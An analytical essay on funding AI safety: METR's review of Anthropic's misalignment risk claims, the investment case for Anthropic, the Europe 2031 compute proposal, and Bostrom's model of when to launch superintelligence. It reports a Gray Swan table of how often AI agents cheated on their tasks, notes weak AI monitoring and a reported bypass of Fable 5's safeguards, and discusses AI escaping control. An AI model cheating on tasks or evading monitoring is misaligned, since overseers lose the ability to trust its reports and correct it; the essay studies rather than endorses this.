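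In October 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026). It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

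After five years of frontier research, Anthropic still could not show that its methods were what kept its models safe. The research may still have helped, since METR could not compare the actual world with one without Anthropic. The review also partly supports both sides on the question of access. METR assessed frontier models without building any, as the critics would like, but it depended on a developer willing to share unpublished evidence.

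Defenders also expect rivals to copy good practice, which Dario Amodei has called a race to the top. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar policies. The British government had asked leading companies for such policies before its AI safety summit that autumn, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause.

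Critics say the rivals copied a weak voluntary standard that helped companies put off regulation. They add that in 2024 Anthropic lobbied against parts of SB 1047, a California safety bill, that would have let the state act before a model caused serious harm. Christiano, who had just become an Anthropic trustee when the policies spread, supported them as a useful step but wrote that they could not replace regulation.

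When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It argued that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. Critics had predicted that Anthropic would change the policy once keeping it became expensive. Defenders answer that Anthropic followed its own procedure for amendments and still does more than OpenAI on most measures of safety. If rivals follow Anthropic's example, they may also drop such promises. The change weakens any estimate from 2021 or 2023 that counted on Anthropic to stop when others would not.

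Another premise is that it is better for a careful company to lead AI development than a careless one. On this view, without Anthropic the leading companies would realistically be OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and people who refuse to work at the frontier leave the decisions to colleagues who worry less. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other laboratory he had seen. He also said he was not sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be handling such dangerous technology.

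In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan compared companies directly. Gray Swan (2026), in *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, reported how often AI agents cheated on their tasks across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

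Anthropic's model cheated about half as often as Google's newer model and far less often than xAI's, but five times as often as the model from OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders had left partly over safety. This counts against the assumption that Anthropic is always the most careful developer. However, cheating on tests is only one sign of how careful a developer is, and a company whose models rarely cheat could still guard its most powerful internal systems badly. Examples withheld from the public version of METR's review suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence indicated.

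The rates in Gray Swan's figures still differ widely, which suggests that good practice does not spread quickly. Google's two models differ almost as much as the best and worst in the table, so a company's reputation is a poor guide to any one of its products.

Critics of all three premises argue that another strong competitor makes everyone go faster. Each strong release from Anthropic gives rivals a reason to hurry, and the company competes with them for chips and investors. A leaked pitch to investors in April 2023 convinced some early supporters that Anthropic now meant to compete on capabilities, and by 2026 its models were among the most capable in the world. Amodei himself now wants legislation to control the pace of frontier AI development.

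Defenders reply that OpenAI and Google would have raced even without Anthropic, and that critics would give up too much for a small delay. Anthropic's founders had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. If they had stayed at OpenAI, the field would have had one fewer competitor, but OpenAI might have moved faster.

A modest change in one estimate can change the sign of the result, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose Anthropic has a one in three chance of building the first AI system powerful enough to cause or prevent a catastrophe, and that its version would be 6 percentage points less likely to end in catastrophe than a rival's. This lowers the overall risk by 2 percentage points. Suppose also that competition from Anthropic makes this system arrive six months sooner. The two effects cancel if each lost month adds a third of a point of risk. N is −1 point if each month adds half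 a point, and +1 point if each adds a sixth.

### What the profit is worth

Displacement reduces an investor's effect on a company more than it reduces the investor's profit. If a venture capitalist would otherwise have bought the same shares, the safety-minded investor has changed little at the company but still owns the shares.

Suppose an investor buys $10 million of a $100 million round, and the company would have raised 90 percent of that $10 million anyway. The investor then adds $1 million, or 1 percent of the round. If the investor is responsible for the same fraction of the company's effect, r is 0.01. This is probably an overestimate, since raising 1 percent less money would likely reduce the company's influence by less than 1 percent. With N at plus or minus 1 percentage point, the company term is plus or minus 0.01 percentage points.

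Now suppose the shares rise 300-fold, while an ordinary investment would have tripled. The extra profit is $3 billion minus $30 million, or $2.97 billion. Suppose also that the investor gives half of it to AI safety, and that each billion dollars of grants lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The profit term is then about 0.15 points, 15 times the size of the company term. It outweighs the company's harm even if none of the money was replaceable.

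An investor in 2021 could not have counted on a 300-fold return. If the expected return was fivefold, the extra profit is $20 million, the gift is $10 million, and the profit term is only 0.001 percentage points. This table gives the total change in the probability of catastrophe in percentage points, where positive figures mean lower risk. It leaves out voice and the displacement of careless investors.

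| Return on the shares | Share of money that would have come anyway | If the company lowers risk | If the company raises risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300-fold | 90% | +0.16 | +0.14 |
| 300-fold | None | +0.25 | +0.05 |
| 5-fold | 90% | +0.011 | −0.009 |
| 5-fold | None | +0.101 | −0.099 |

With 90 percent displacement, the profit makes up for funding a harmful company once the expected return reaches 23-fold. In hindsight, a 300-fold rise is a reasonable figure. Anthropic closed its first day of trading worth $1.27 trillion, about 2,750 times its 2021 valuation, although later share sales reduced early investors' percentage stakes. But a funder who cites the profit to defend the decision is judging it by its result, unless they expected a similar profit at the time.

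The profit also has to reach someone who will spend it well. By Huxiu's rough calculation, Bankman-Fried's stake would have been worth more than $30 billion at Anthropic's proposed listing price. The FTX bankruptcy estate made a profit of about $836 million on the stake, and the proceeds went to creditors.

Tallinn described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that his giving is more needed if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares do well. Brigitte Roth Tran (2017) had made a similar case for charitable endowments in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*. If a company's profits rise with the problem a charity fights, holding more of the company's shares gives the charity more money when it needs it most.

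Tallinn conceded that he could not easily turn shares in private companies into cash, so this hedge works badly if dangerous AI arrives very soon. Money also tends to achieve less when other donors have plenty of it. By Cameron's figures, Anthropic employees' shares and options were worth over $270 billion after the first day of trading. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the co-founders have promised to give away most of their wealth. If many shareholders fund the same causes at once, the estimate of 0.1 points per billion dollars may be far too optimistic.

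### The investors' own verdicts

In 2023 Tallinn judged that his plan to steer AI companies by investing in them had failed. Two years later he did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest in Anthropic, though he allowed that a difference might still become apparent. These judgements are compatible, because if other investors would have supplied most of the money anyway, he could have failed to steer the company without doing much to speed it up.

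Tallinn had once hoped to encourage restraint as an investor, but by December 2026 he wanted the training of new models to stop. He told the BBC that he expected extinction within a few years if AI escaped human control (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). He said existing models could stay in use, and he described the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models as a step in the right direction.

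Moskovitz told The New York Times that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested "to promote safety, not racing". He also said that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. In early 2025 the couple moved their shares, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot yet tell what the profit will pay for.

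## Europe 2031 and the proposal to build up a region's AI sector

A funder can try to build up AI across a whole region instead of backing one company. In June 2026 a group of researchers, think-tank staff and investors published Europe 2031, a fictional scenario that argues for doing this in Europe. In the story, Europe spends too little on AI and comes to depend on American models. The US government starts rationing them by country in 2029, and by 2031 Europe must choose between becoming an American protectorate, handing its future to China and declining alone.

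To avoid this, *Europe 2031* recommends building data centres on a scale that Europe has never attempted in peacetime. It also calls for easier adoption of AI at work, support for European robotics, and a coalition with countries such as Canada and Japan. Europe 2031's *About* (2026) offers to connect people who have talent or ideas with philanthropic funders. Those funders could not afford to build the data centres, so they would pay for research and lobbying instead. The expected value of a donation is therefore the chance that it changes European policy multiplied by the value of the change.

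The argument for the policy is that compute on European soil gives Europe bargaining power, which secures access to frontier models, and that this access brings prosperity and political independence.

### The compute figures

Europe 2031 calls for Europe to host 15 percent of the world's AI compute by 2031, up from about 5 percent. In a long critique of the scenario on Substack, Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, puts the target at 55 gigawatts, compared with about 2 gigawatts today. Running continuously, that much compute would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany used in 2024.

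These figures agree with Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which predicts about 370 GW of AI compute worldwide in 2031. Fifteen percent of that is 55.5 GW. Running 55 GW for all 8,760 hours in a year would use 482 TWh, though data centres rarely run at full power all year.

The comparison between 2 GW and 55 GW still exaggerates what the policy would change. The authors expect Europe to reach almost 21 GW by 2031 under current policies, so the counterfactual effect of the proposal is about 34 GW, or 300 TWh a year. Their forecast implies roughly these shares of world AI compute in 2031:

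| Region | Current policies | Europe reaches its target |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Just over 5% | 15% |
| United States | Just under 70% | About 60% |
| China | About 15% | About 13.5% |
| Rest of the world | About 11% | Slightly less than 11% |

The 21 GW figure assumes that companies will complete most of the projects they have announced. According to the website AI World, the ten largest projects make up more than half of Europe's planned capacity, so cancelling a few of them would lower the figure substantially.

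The world total is even less certain. Roland Berger's *Data center study 2026* (2026) projects nearly 350 GW for all data centres by 2035, with AI making up almost 60 percent of the load, or about 210 GW. That is far below the 370 GW of AI compute that Europe 2031 expects four years earlier, and 15 percent of it is only about 31 GW. Europe 2031 checks its total against the supply of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips. It calculates that with half their capacity devoted to AI, these machines could produce enough chips for 390 to 430 GW between 2026 and 2031. This suggests that manufacturers could print the chips, but it does not show that customers will pay for them or that grids can power them.

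Even the lower figure would be a huge expansion for Europe. MUFG's *AI Weekly* (2026) cites an industry forecast that computing equipment in Europe's colocation centres, which rent space to other companies' computers, will grow from 10.4 GW in 2026 to 23.6 GW in 2031. The 55 GW target is more than twice the 2031 forecast and covers only AI.

### Would data centres give Europe bargaining power?

"Europe 2031" argues that foreign governments and companies would hesitate to cut off a continent that hosts much of their compute. An early draft of the story explains why hosting might matter more than being a good customer. By 2029, compute is so scarce that American labs hardly notice losing European sales, because they can use the same capacity at home. They would find it much harder to replace European data centers holding a seventh of the world's chips.

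Europe cannot build this much by itself, so *Europe 2031* proposes working with American cloud companies, on terms that keep the data centres under European law and guarantee access to frontier models. Critics object that this would try to reduce Europe's dependence on American technology by installing more of it. Daan Juijn, who co-wrote *Europe 2031*, replied in an interview with Schaefer (2026), *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, that few European firms can build data centres at scale. He added that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American-owned centres, but only if they were in Europe.

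Carrying out that threat would hurt European businesses, which would be using many of the same machines. Washington could also retaliate. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay on strategies for countries outside the United States and China, points out that a country with its own data centres still depends on others for hardware and maintenance. If the United States banned sales of new chips to Europe, the existing ones would keep working but become steadily less useful.

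The timing is also a problem, because "Europe 2031" projects that most of the extra capacity will open in 2030 or 2031, while the rationing in its scenario starts in 2029. Half-finished data centres might give Europe some influence over the companies paying for them, though surely less than working ones would.

Europe already controls something everyone in AI needs, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. In the story this does Europe little good, because other countries fail to support the Netherlands when Washington puts pressure on it, and a later vote on trade retaliation fails. Governments that could not agree to use ASML as leverage might not agree to switch off data centres either. The plan therefore depends on political unity as well as compute, which may be why "Europe 2031" favours a small coalition over the whole European Union.

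Kaltheuner doubts that any guarantee from Washington would last. The rationing in the story is a routine American decision made during a shortage, and a promise of access is least reliable when it becomes hard to keep. Kaltheuner also notes that Europe's proposed coalition partners would compete with it for the same chips.

### Kaltheuner's five premises

Suppose Europe did secure access. Kaltheuner argues that five more things must be true for the plan to be worth its price.

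The plan assumes that AI will transform economies within years and that businesses will adopt it quickly. Kaltheuner cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that even transformative technologies spread slowly and unevenly. Europe 2031 counters that forecasts from Silicon Valley have been far more accurate than those of European sceptics, and that AI already writes most of the software at the leading labs. The software example is weak evidence about the rest of the economy, because software companies can change their tools faster than hospitals or courts can. But the scenario does not depend on rapid adoption everywhere, since much of the damage in it comes from American firms adopting AI quickly while European firms adopt it slowly. If that is right, access to AI will not be enough to rescue Europe, and the proposed labour reforms matter as much as the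 data centres.

Frontier models must also keep their lead over other models. Kaltheuner cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that other models were one to two years behind the frontier in 2023 and 2024 but are now only three or four months behind. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scores within a few points of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on many benchmarks. Anton Leicht, an AI policy writer whose advice shaped the scenario, expects the lag to grow again, partly because labs and governments are restricting access to the best models, which makes them harder to imitate, according to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a summary of an 80,000 Hours podcast interview.

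The draft story contains another reply to Epoch's figures. A European company stays about a year behind the Americans, but progress speeds up, so that lag grows from one generation of models to several. Four months could matter more in 2029 than a year did in 2023. This depends on AI research accelerating itself, as the authors expect. So far, the measured gap has been shrinking.

Kaltheuner's next premise is that frontier models make their owners, and their owners' home countries, rich. The labs have together lost tens of billions of dollars, and if their models become interchangeable, competition will push prices towards the cost of running them. Anthropic's trillion-dollar valuation suggests that investors expect large profits, but they could be wrong. Europe could gain from using the models even if the labs never made much money, especially if the models were cheap. The premise matters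 more for the claim that America will pull ahead by owning the labs.

The most important premise is that frontier models are valuable to the countries using them. Europe would keep only the value left after paying for the models and cloud services. Suppose a frontier model does €100 worth of work and costs €60, while an open model does €85 worth of work and costs €20. The user would gain €65 from the open model but only €40 from the frontier model, even though the frontier model is better.

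The best counterexample in "Europe 2031" is computer security, where second-best may not be good enough. Anthropic says its Mythos 5 model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. In the story, the organisations that switched early to weaker European providers are the ones that end up paying ransoms when a model of similar ability becomes free to download. Frontier access could well be essential in security but not worth the money in most other work. In that case, Europe should secure it for hospitals and power grids first, which would take much less than 55 GW.

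One reader, posting as pmanen, noted that the scenario requires AI to be powerful enough to ruin economies that lack the best version, but not so powerful that it creates abundance for everyone.

Finally, Europe 2031 argues that Europe can succeed in robotics and industrial AI, even though it has probably lost the contest in language models. European manufacturers have the factories, industrial data and knowledge of processes that such systems need. Kaltheuner answers that American companies are already competing in these fields. Amazon has more than a million industrial robots and gives robotics start-ups credits to run their businesses on its cloud, so European robots might depend on a rival's infrastructure. Kaltheuner adds that robotics needs far less compute than the proposed 55 GW build-out would provide, and perhaps a more specialised kind, so success in robotics would not by itself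 justify the build-out.

### How likely is the whole argument to hold?

If the five premises are independent and each has a 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 17 percent

If each of the story's five steps has a 90 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 59 percent. A reader could therefore find every step plausible and still be wrong to expect the ending.

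Simple multiplication is probably too pessimistic here, because the premises are correlated. If AI starts to improve itself rapidly, the frontier's lead is more likely to last and the best models are more likely to be worth paying for. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance of rapid progress, in which case each premise has a 90 percent chance of being true, and a 40 percent chance of slower progress, in which case each has a 40 percent chance. Each premise still has a 70 percent chance overall. The chance that all five are true is now

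0.6 × 0.9⁵ + 0.4 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 36 percent

Some premises could make others less likely. For example, if the labs charge high prices, their owners keep more of the value and their users keep less. A careful estimate would therefore use the probability of each premise given that the earlier ones are true.

Kaltheuner's claim that all five premises need to hold seems too strict. Europe could benefit from frontier access even if the labs don't make large profits and Europe doesn't succeed in robotics. The case for access depends mainly on fast adoption, a lasting lead and value to users.

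| Premises needed | Relationship | Chance of each | Chance that all hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | Independent | 70% | 17% |
| Five | Independent | 90% | 59% |
| Five | Correlated, as above | 70% | 36% |
| Three | Independent | 70% | 34% |
| Three | Correlated, as above | 70% | 46% |

None of these figures includes the chance that Europe builds the data centres and that they secure access. If the chance of both is 50 percent, every figure in the last column halves.

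The break-even probability also depends on what happens if the build-out fails. A build-out that costs 30 units and is worth 100 if everything works, and nothing otherwise, breaks even at a 30 percent probability of success. If half of the failures leave Europe with data centres worth 20 units, perhaps because they can run open models instead, the break-even probability falls to 22 percent. Kaltheuner worries that failure could do more harm than wasting money, by making Europe more dependent on three American cloud companies. If every failure instead does 10 units of damage on top of the cost, the break-even probability is 36 percent.

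If the project failed, new power plants and grid connections would probably hold their value better than the chips. AI World predicts that most of the AI compute installed in 2026 will be out of date for training large models by 2031. A government unsure of the premises could therefore start with electricity and permits and order the chips later, although waiting would also delay any bargaining power.

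### Would it speed up AI?

Besides making Europe richer and more independent, the build-out might accelerate AI worldwide, which matters to a funder worried about catastrophe.

The authors think it would not. Chip factories already run close to full capacity, so a chip installed in France is one that Virginia or Abu Dhabi does not get. ARY News' *Europe’s viral doomsday scenario explained* reports that Alex Petropoulos, another author, considers the world's supply of data centres entirely inflexible. In *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry*, the foreign-policy researcher Sarah Weiler asks whether this is true, and whether extra demand for data centres would speed up progress.

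There are reasons to share Weiler's doubt. Europe 2031 says in a footnote to its forecast that data centres might open sooner if Europe could connect them to power faster than other Western regions, though it calls even the direction of this effect uncertain. In the draft story, Europe's main attraction for American companies is speed, because opening one data centre a month early is worth billions to them. A chip that starts work a month earlier adds to the world's compute for that month, even if the factory makes no more chips. Europe 2031 also calls for European investment in semiconductors and the rest of the supply chain, which could eventually raise the number of chips.

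The effect on world compute depends on how much of the extra 34 GW would otherwise have gone elsewhere. If 90 percent would have, the world gains 3.4 GW, or about 0.9 percent. Europe 2031 forecasts that world compute will be growing by 25 percent a year by 2031, and at that rate the world reaches the same total about 15 days sooner. If none would have gone elsewhere, the gain is 34 GW and the world reaches that total nearly five months sooner.

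If the supply of chips is fixed, the sign of the proposal's expected value depends on whether moving chips to Europe makes AI safer. Europe 2031 says that a stronger Europe would make AI safer, supports the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and accepts that advanced AI could cause human extinction. But if American companies own the data centres and use them for American models, the same developers may still control most of the chips. European governments would gain the power to switch some of those chips off, which might help if the world ever agreed to slow AI development.

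Courting American companies could also reduce Europe's influence over safety. Weiler fears that governments would weaken AI rules, along with environmental and labour standards, to attract them. Risto Uuk, who leads European policy research at the Future of Life Institute, told Schaefer that Europe should avoid copying the American model because of the consequences for safety.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a stronger Europe lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and each month of acceleration raises it by the same amount. World compute grows by about 7 GW a month, a fifth of the build-out's 34 GW. The build-out then reduces risk only if it adds less than a month's growth to world compute, which means that at least 80 percent of its chips would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Europe 2031 assumes a fixed supply of chips, so all of them would have, and the build-out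 reduces risk. A funder who expects Europe to have little influence on safety would need nearly all the chips to be diverted from elsewhere.

### The American order of June 2026

Within days of the scenario's publication, the US government took a step much like one the scenario describes for 2029. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on 12 June the government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Because Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone.

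Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. The Commerce Department had advised companies that using software remotely over the cloud was not an export. The order required a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country, although one of the rules it cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

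American organisations got access back first, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

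The order is strong evidence that the US government can cut off foreign users overnight and will not necessarily exempt its allies. A European government that thought this unlikely should now plan for it. But the government issued the order because of a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, whereas the rationing in the story results from scarce compute. The order also cut off Americans while Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners, and that disruption gives the US government some reason not to repeat it.

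The order also doesn't settle any of Kaltheuner's five premises. Access stopped for less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models remained available, so the episode is weak evidence of how much harm a long exclusion would do. Anthropic says several older or rival models could find the same software flaws that had alarmed the government, which would suggest that close substitutes existed for this task, but Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger.

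Locating data centres in Europe would not have helped European users either, because the order applied to people, wherever they were and whatever server they used. More compute in Europe would have made a difference only if fear of retaliation had stopped Washington from issuing the order.

### Joining the American supply chain, or needing it less

Leicht's preferred strategy for countries outside the United States and China overlaps with the one in Europe 2031. American companies would build the frontier models, and US allies would contribute data centres, advanced manufacturing and parts of the chip supply chain. An ally could build data centres quickly and offer them in return for access to models. Europe 2031 proposes the same exchange, but puts more emphasis on European law and a coalition that can resist Washington. In *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, Leicht argued that an ally's contribution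 should be valuable enough to stop a great power from exploiting the ally's dependence.

European governments have taken a step in this direction. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI supply chains, in late June 2026, after initial opposition from France. Joining costs far less than building 34 GW of data centres and would be easier to reverse. However, the US government still decides whether Europeans get access to models, and it had barred them from two models earlier that month.

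If that strategy fails, Leicht thinks allied countries could protect themselves only by building a frontier model of their own. According to Tom Reed's summary of the interview, Leicht estimates this would cost roughly $500 billion over four years, rising by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. Leicht doubts that it will happen.

These figures allow a rough comparison between starting now and waiting. A project that starts in a year would cost $700 billion instead of $500 billion, but the allies would pay only if they needed it. Waiting is cheaper on average unless the chance of needing it is above 500 ÷ 700, or 71 percent. This comparison leaves out the harm the allies would suffer while they had no model, which could be very large if access ended suddenly. It also assumes that a late project could still catch up.

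A shared model and a coalition built on chips might both fail for the same political reason. guywj argues in *The Future's Not Set* that the United States could break up either group by offering separate deals to individual members. Funding both plans would do little to reduce this risk. The money might be better spent on work to keep the members together, since both plans depend on that.

Kaltheuner would rather see Europe reduce its dependence. It could train smaller models from scratch or adapt open ones that are already close to the frontier. Governments could also promise to buy from European cloud companies, which need customers to justify AI-grade data centres but can't win those customers until the data centres exist. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe told Schaefer that Europe should build on its strengths in lithography, chip packaging and specialised models. These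 investments would probably cost much less than the full build-out and would hold their value better if frontier models' lead kept shrinking. If the lead grew, relying on them would leave Europe well behind in the fields where having the best model matters most.

"Europe 2031" removes open models from its story by having the United States and China ban them. Kaltheuner replies that China would be giving up its best means of spreading its technology, and that nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded. The second point should also worry a funder who fears catastrophe, because if Europe paid for a powerful open model that later turned out to be dangerous, it could not recall it. Specialised models for medicine or factories avoid most of this problem, but they would do little to replace a frontier model that the United States had switched off.

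## The case for acceleration: Bostrom's timing model and its critics

Building data centres in Europe would speed up AI only as a side effect. Other funders want to speed it up because people are dying now of diseases that advanced AI might cure. In February 2026 Bostrom published a detailed calculation that supports their case, a model of when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The model takes the person-affecting view, so only people alive today count.

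Bostrom compares AI development to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". He thinks the comparison to Russian roulette is wrong because, without a medical revolution, everyone now alive will die anyway, most of them within decades.

### When a gamble with extinction lengthens life

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from a world life expectancy of about 73. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, roughly 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If launching it today would kill everyone with probability x, the launch raises life expectancy when

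(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent

The general version allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life is twice as good afterwards, the limit rises to 98.6 percent.

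This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent. The model also assumes that a safe AI is certain to deliver the medicine. If a safe superintelligence instead had a 10 percent chance of delivering 1,400 years and otherwise changed nothing, life expectancy after a safe launch would be 176 years and the limit would be 77 percent. With a 1 percent chance, the limit would be 25 percent, so even someone who doubts that anyone will cure ageing could accept a large risk on this reasoning.

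The calculation compares launching now with never launching, but the more practical question is how long to wait. According to Bostrom, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

### How long to wait

Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed fraction, g, of the remaining risk each year. If the risk today is p₀, the risk after t years is

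P = p₀ × e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g)

Waiting lowers the risk by r × P a year. It also costs the lives of people who die before the launch and would have benefited if it had gone well. Life expectancy keeps rising with delay as long as

r × P > m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

The small term m₁ is a credit for the time that people live while they wait. Take a risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year. At first it drops at about 2.1 percentage points a year, while waiting costs about 1.9, so a short delay is worthwhile. The two sides become equal when

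P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

which is 18.6 percent in this example. The risk reaches that level after

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)] ≈ 8 months

The waiting times below are Bostrom's, and the launch thresholds follow from his formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk is now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
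| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In Bostrom's model, long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work makes moderate progress. If progress is very fast, the work is soon done, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. The slow case has the uncomfortable implication that people should accept more danger the worse they are at making AI safe.

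Many people care less about benefits in the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years and one of 40 is worth about 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much. Without any safety progress, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to 44 percent. Someone facing a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year would wait 29 years instead of launching at once. The discount rate matters much less when safety progress is faster. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, discounting lengthens the wait only from 9.4 to 11.3 years, and if it falls by 50 percent a year, the wait stays at 3.9 years.

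If life after the launch is also twice as good, the 29-year wait disappears again and the 11.3-year wait shrinks to 6.7. Impatient people then have a reason to hurry, since delay postpones the better life.

The best launch date also depends on who is choosing. If risk falls by a tenth each year, the formula implies that a person with 10 years left to live should accept a launch at 48 percent risk, while a person with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13 percent. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor, who have the least to lose, favours an earlier launch.

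The model's constant death rate overstates the harm of a short wait, which depends on how many people die during it. If people live another 40 years on average and the death rate is constant, 2.5 percent of them die each year, or 200 million out of 8 billion. The actual number is about 62 million, or 0.8 percent, because much of the world's population is young and will die later. With the actual rate in the formula, the threshold in the 10 percent row drops from 19 percent to about 6 percent, and someone facing a 20 percent risk should wait about a decade instead of eight months.

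### Fast to capability, slow to deploy

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once the finished system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help them. In his illustrative figures, risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after that point and by 25 percent over the following year, for a total reduction of almost half. The rate then drops to 5 or 10 percent a year, and eventually to 2 percent.

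Bostrom therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning reaching the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment. If superintelligence would normally be five years away and the initial risk is 20 or 50 percent, his best plan is to bring the capability forward by the full five years and then pause for 1.3 years. If the initial risk is 80 percent, his best plan is not to speed up, and to pause for 2.2 years before full deployment.

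A funder can pay to speed up AI development but may be unable to guarantee the pause. The table below gives life expectancy in undiscounted years, assuming an initial risk of 50 percent that ordinary safety work reduces by 5 percent a year. "Fast" means the capability arrives now instead of in five years. The last column uses the actual death rate instead of Bostrom's.

| Plan | Death rate of 2.5% a year | Death rate of 0.8% a year |
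|---|---|---|
| Fast, with a 1.3-year pause | 1,002 | 1,025 |
| Normal speed, with the pause | 960 | 1,070 |
| Normal speed, no pause | 762 | 831 |
| Fast, no pause | 700 | 700 |

In both columns, the pause affects the result far more than the speed does. On Bostrom's death rate, acceleration adds 42 years if the pause happens and removes 62 if it doesn't, so it helps only if the chance of a pause is above about 60 percent. On the true death rate, acceleration removes years whether or not the pause happens. A 3 percent discount rate and a doubled quality of life make the two plans with a pause almost equal again, but the case for speed then depends as much on impatience as on the number of people dying.

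It is also unclear who would pause. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer use its lead to take extra precautions, which needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he thinks current leads are a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but with more risk of becoming permanent or pushing the work into military programmes. Pausing too early could also make people less willing to pause later, when it would do more good.

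In Bostrom's most elaborate version, the launch date depends on safety tests instead of being fixed in advance. Developers launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In his model, testing raises expected value even though each test is weak, as long as the people in charge act on what they learn.

### Future people, and Barnett's case against counting them

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies prevents more than 10 trillion possible lives. Extinction would prevent all future lives, so when he counted everyone who might ever live, he concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

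The two papers are consistent. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone concerned only with existing people must balance the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first, and his 2026 model calculates that balance.

Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues that Bostrom's 2003 reasoning fits asteroids but not AI. A large enough asteroid could end any chance of a civilisation spreading from Earth, but AI systems that killed everyone would probably survive, build their own civilisation and perhaps settle the galaxy. Barnett still regards this outcome as an absolute disaster for the 8 billion people alive, but he thinks the loss is limited to that scale and can be weighed against the billions of lives that AI might save or improve. An AI with technology advanced enough to exterminate humanity could also use it to cure ageing.

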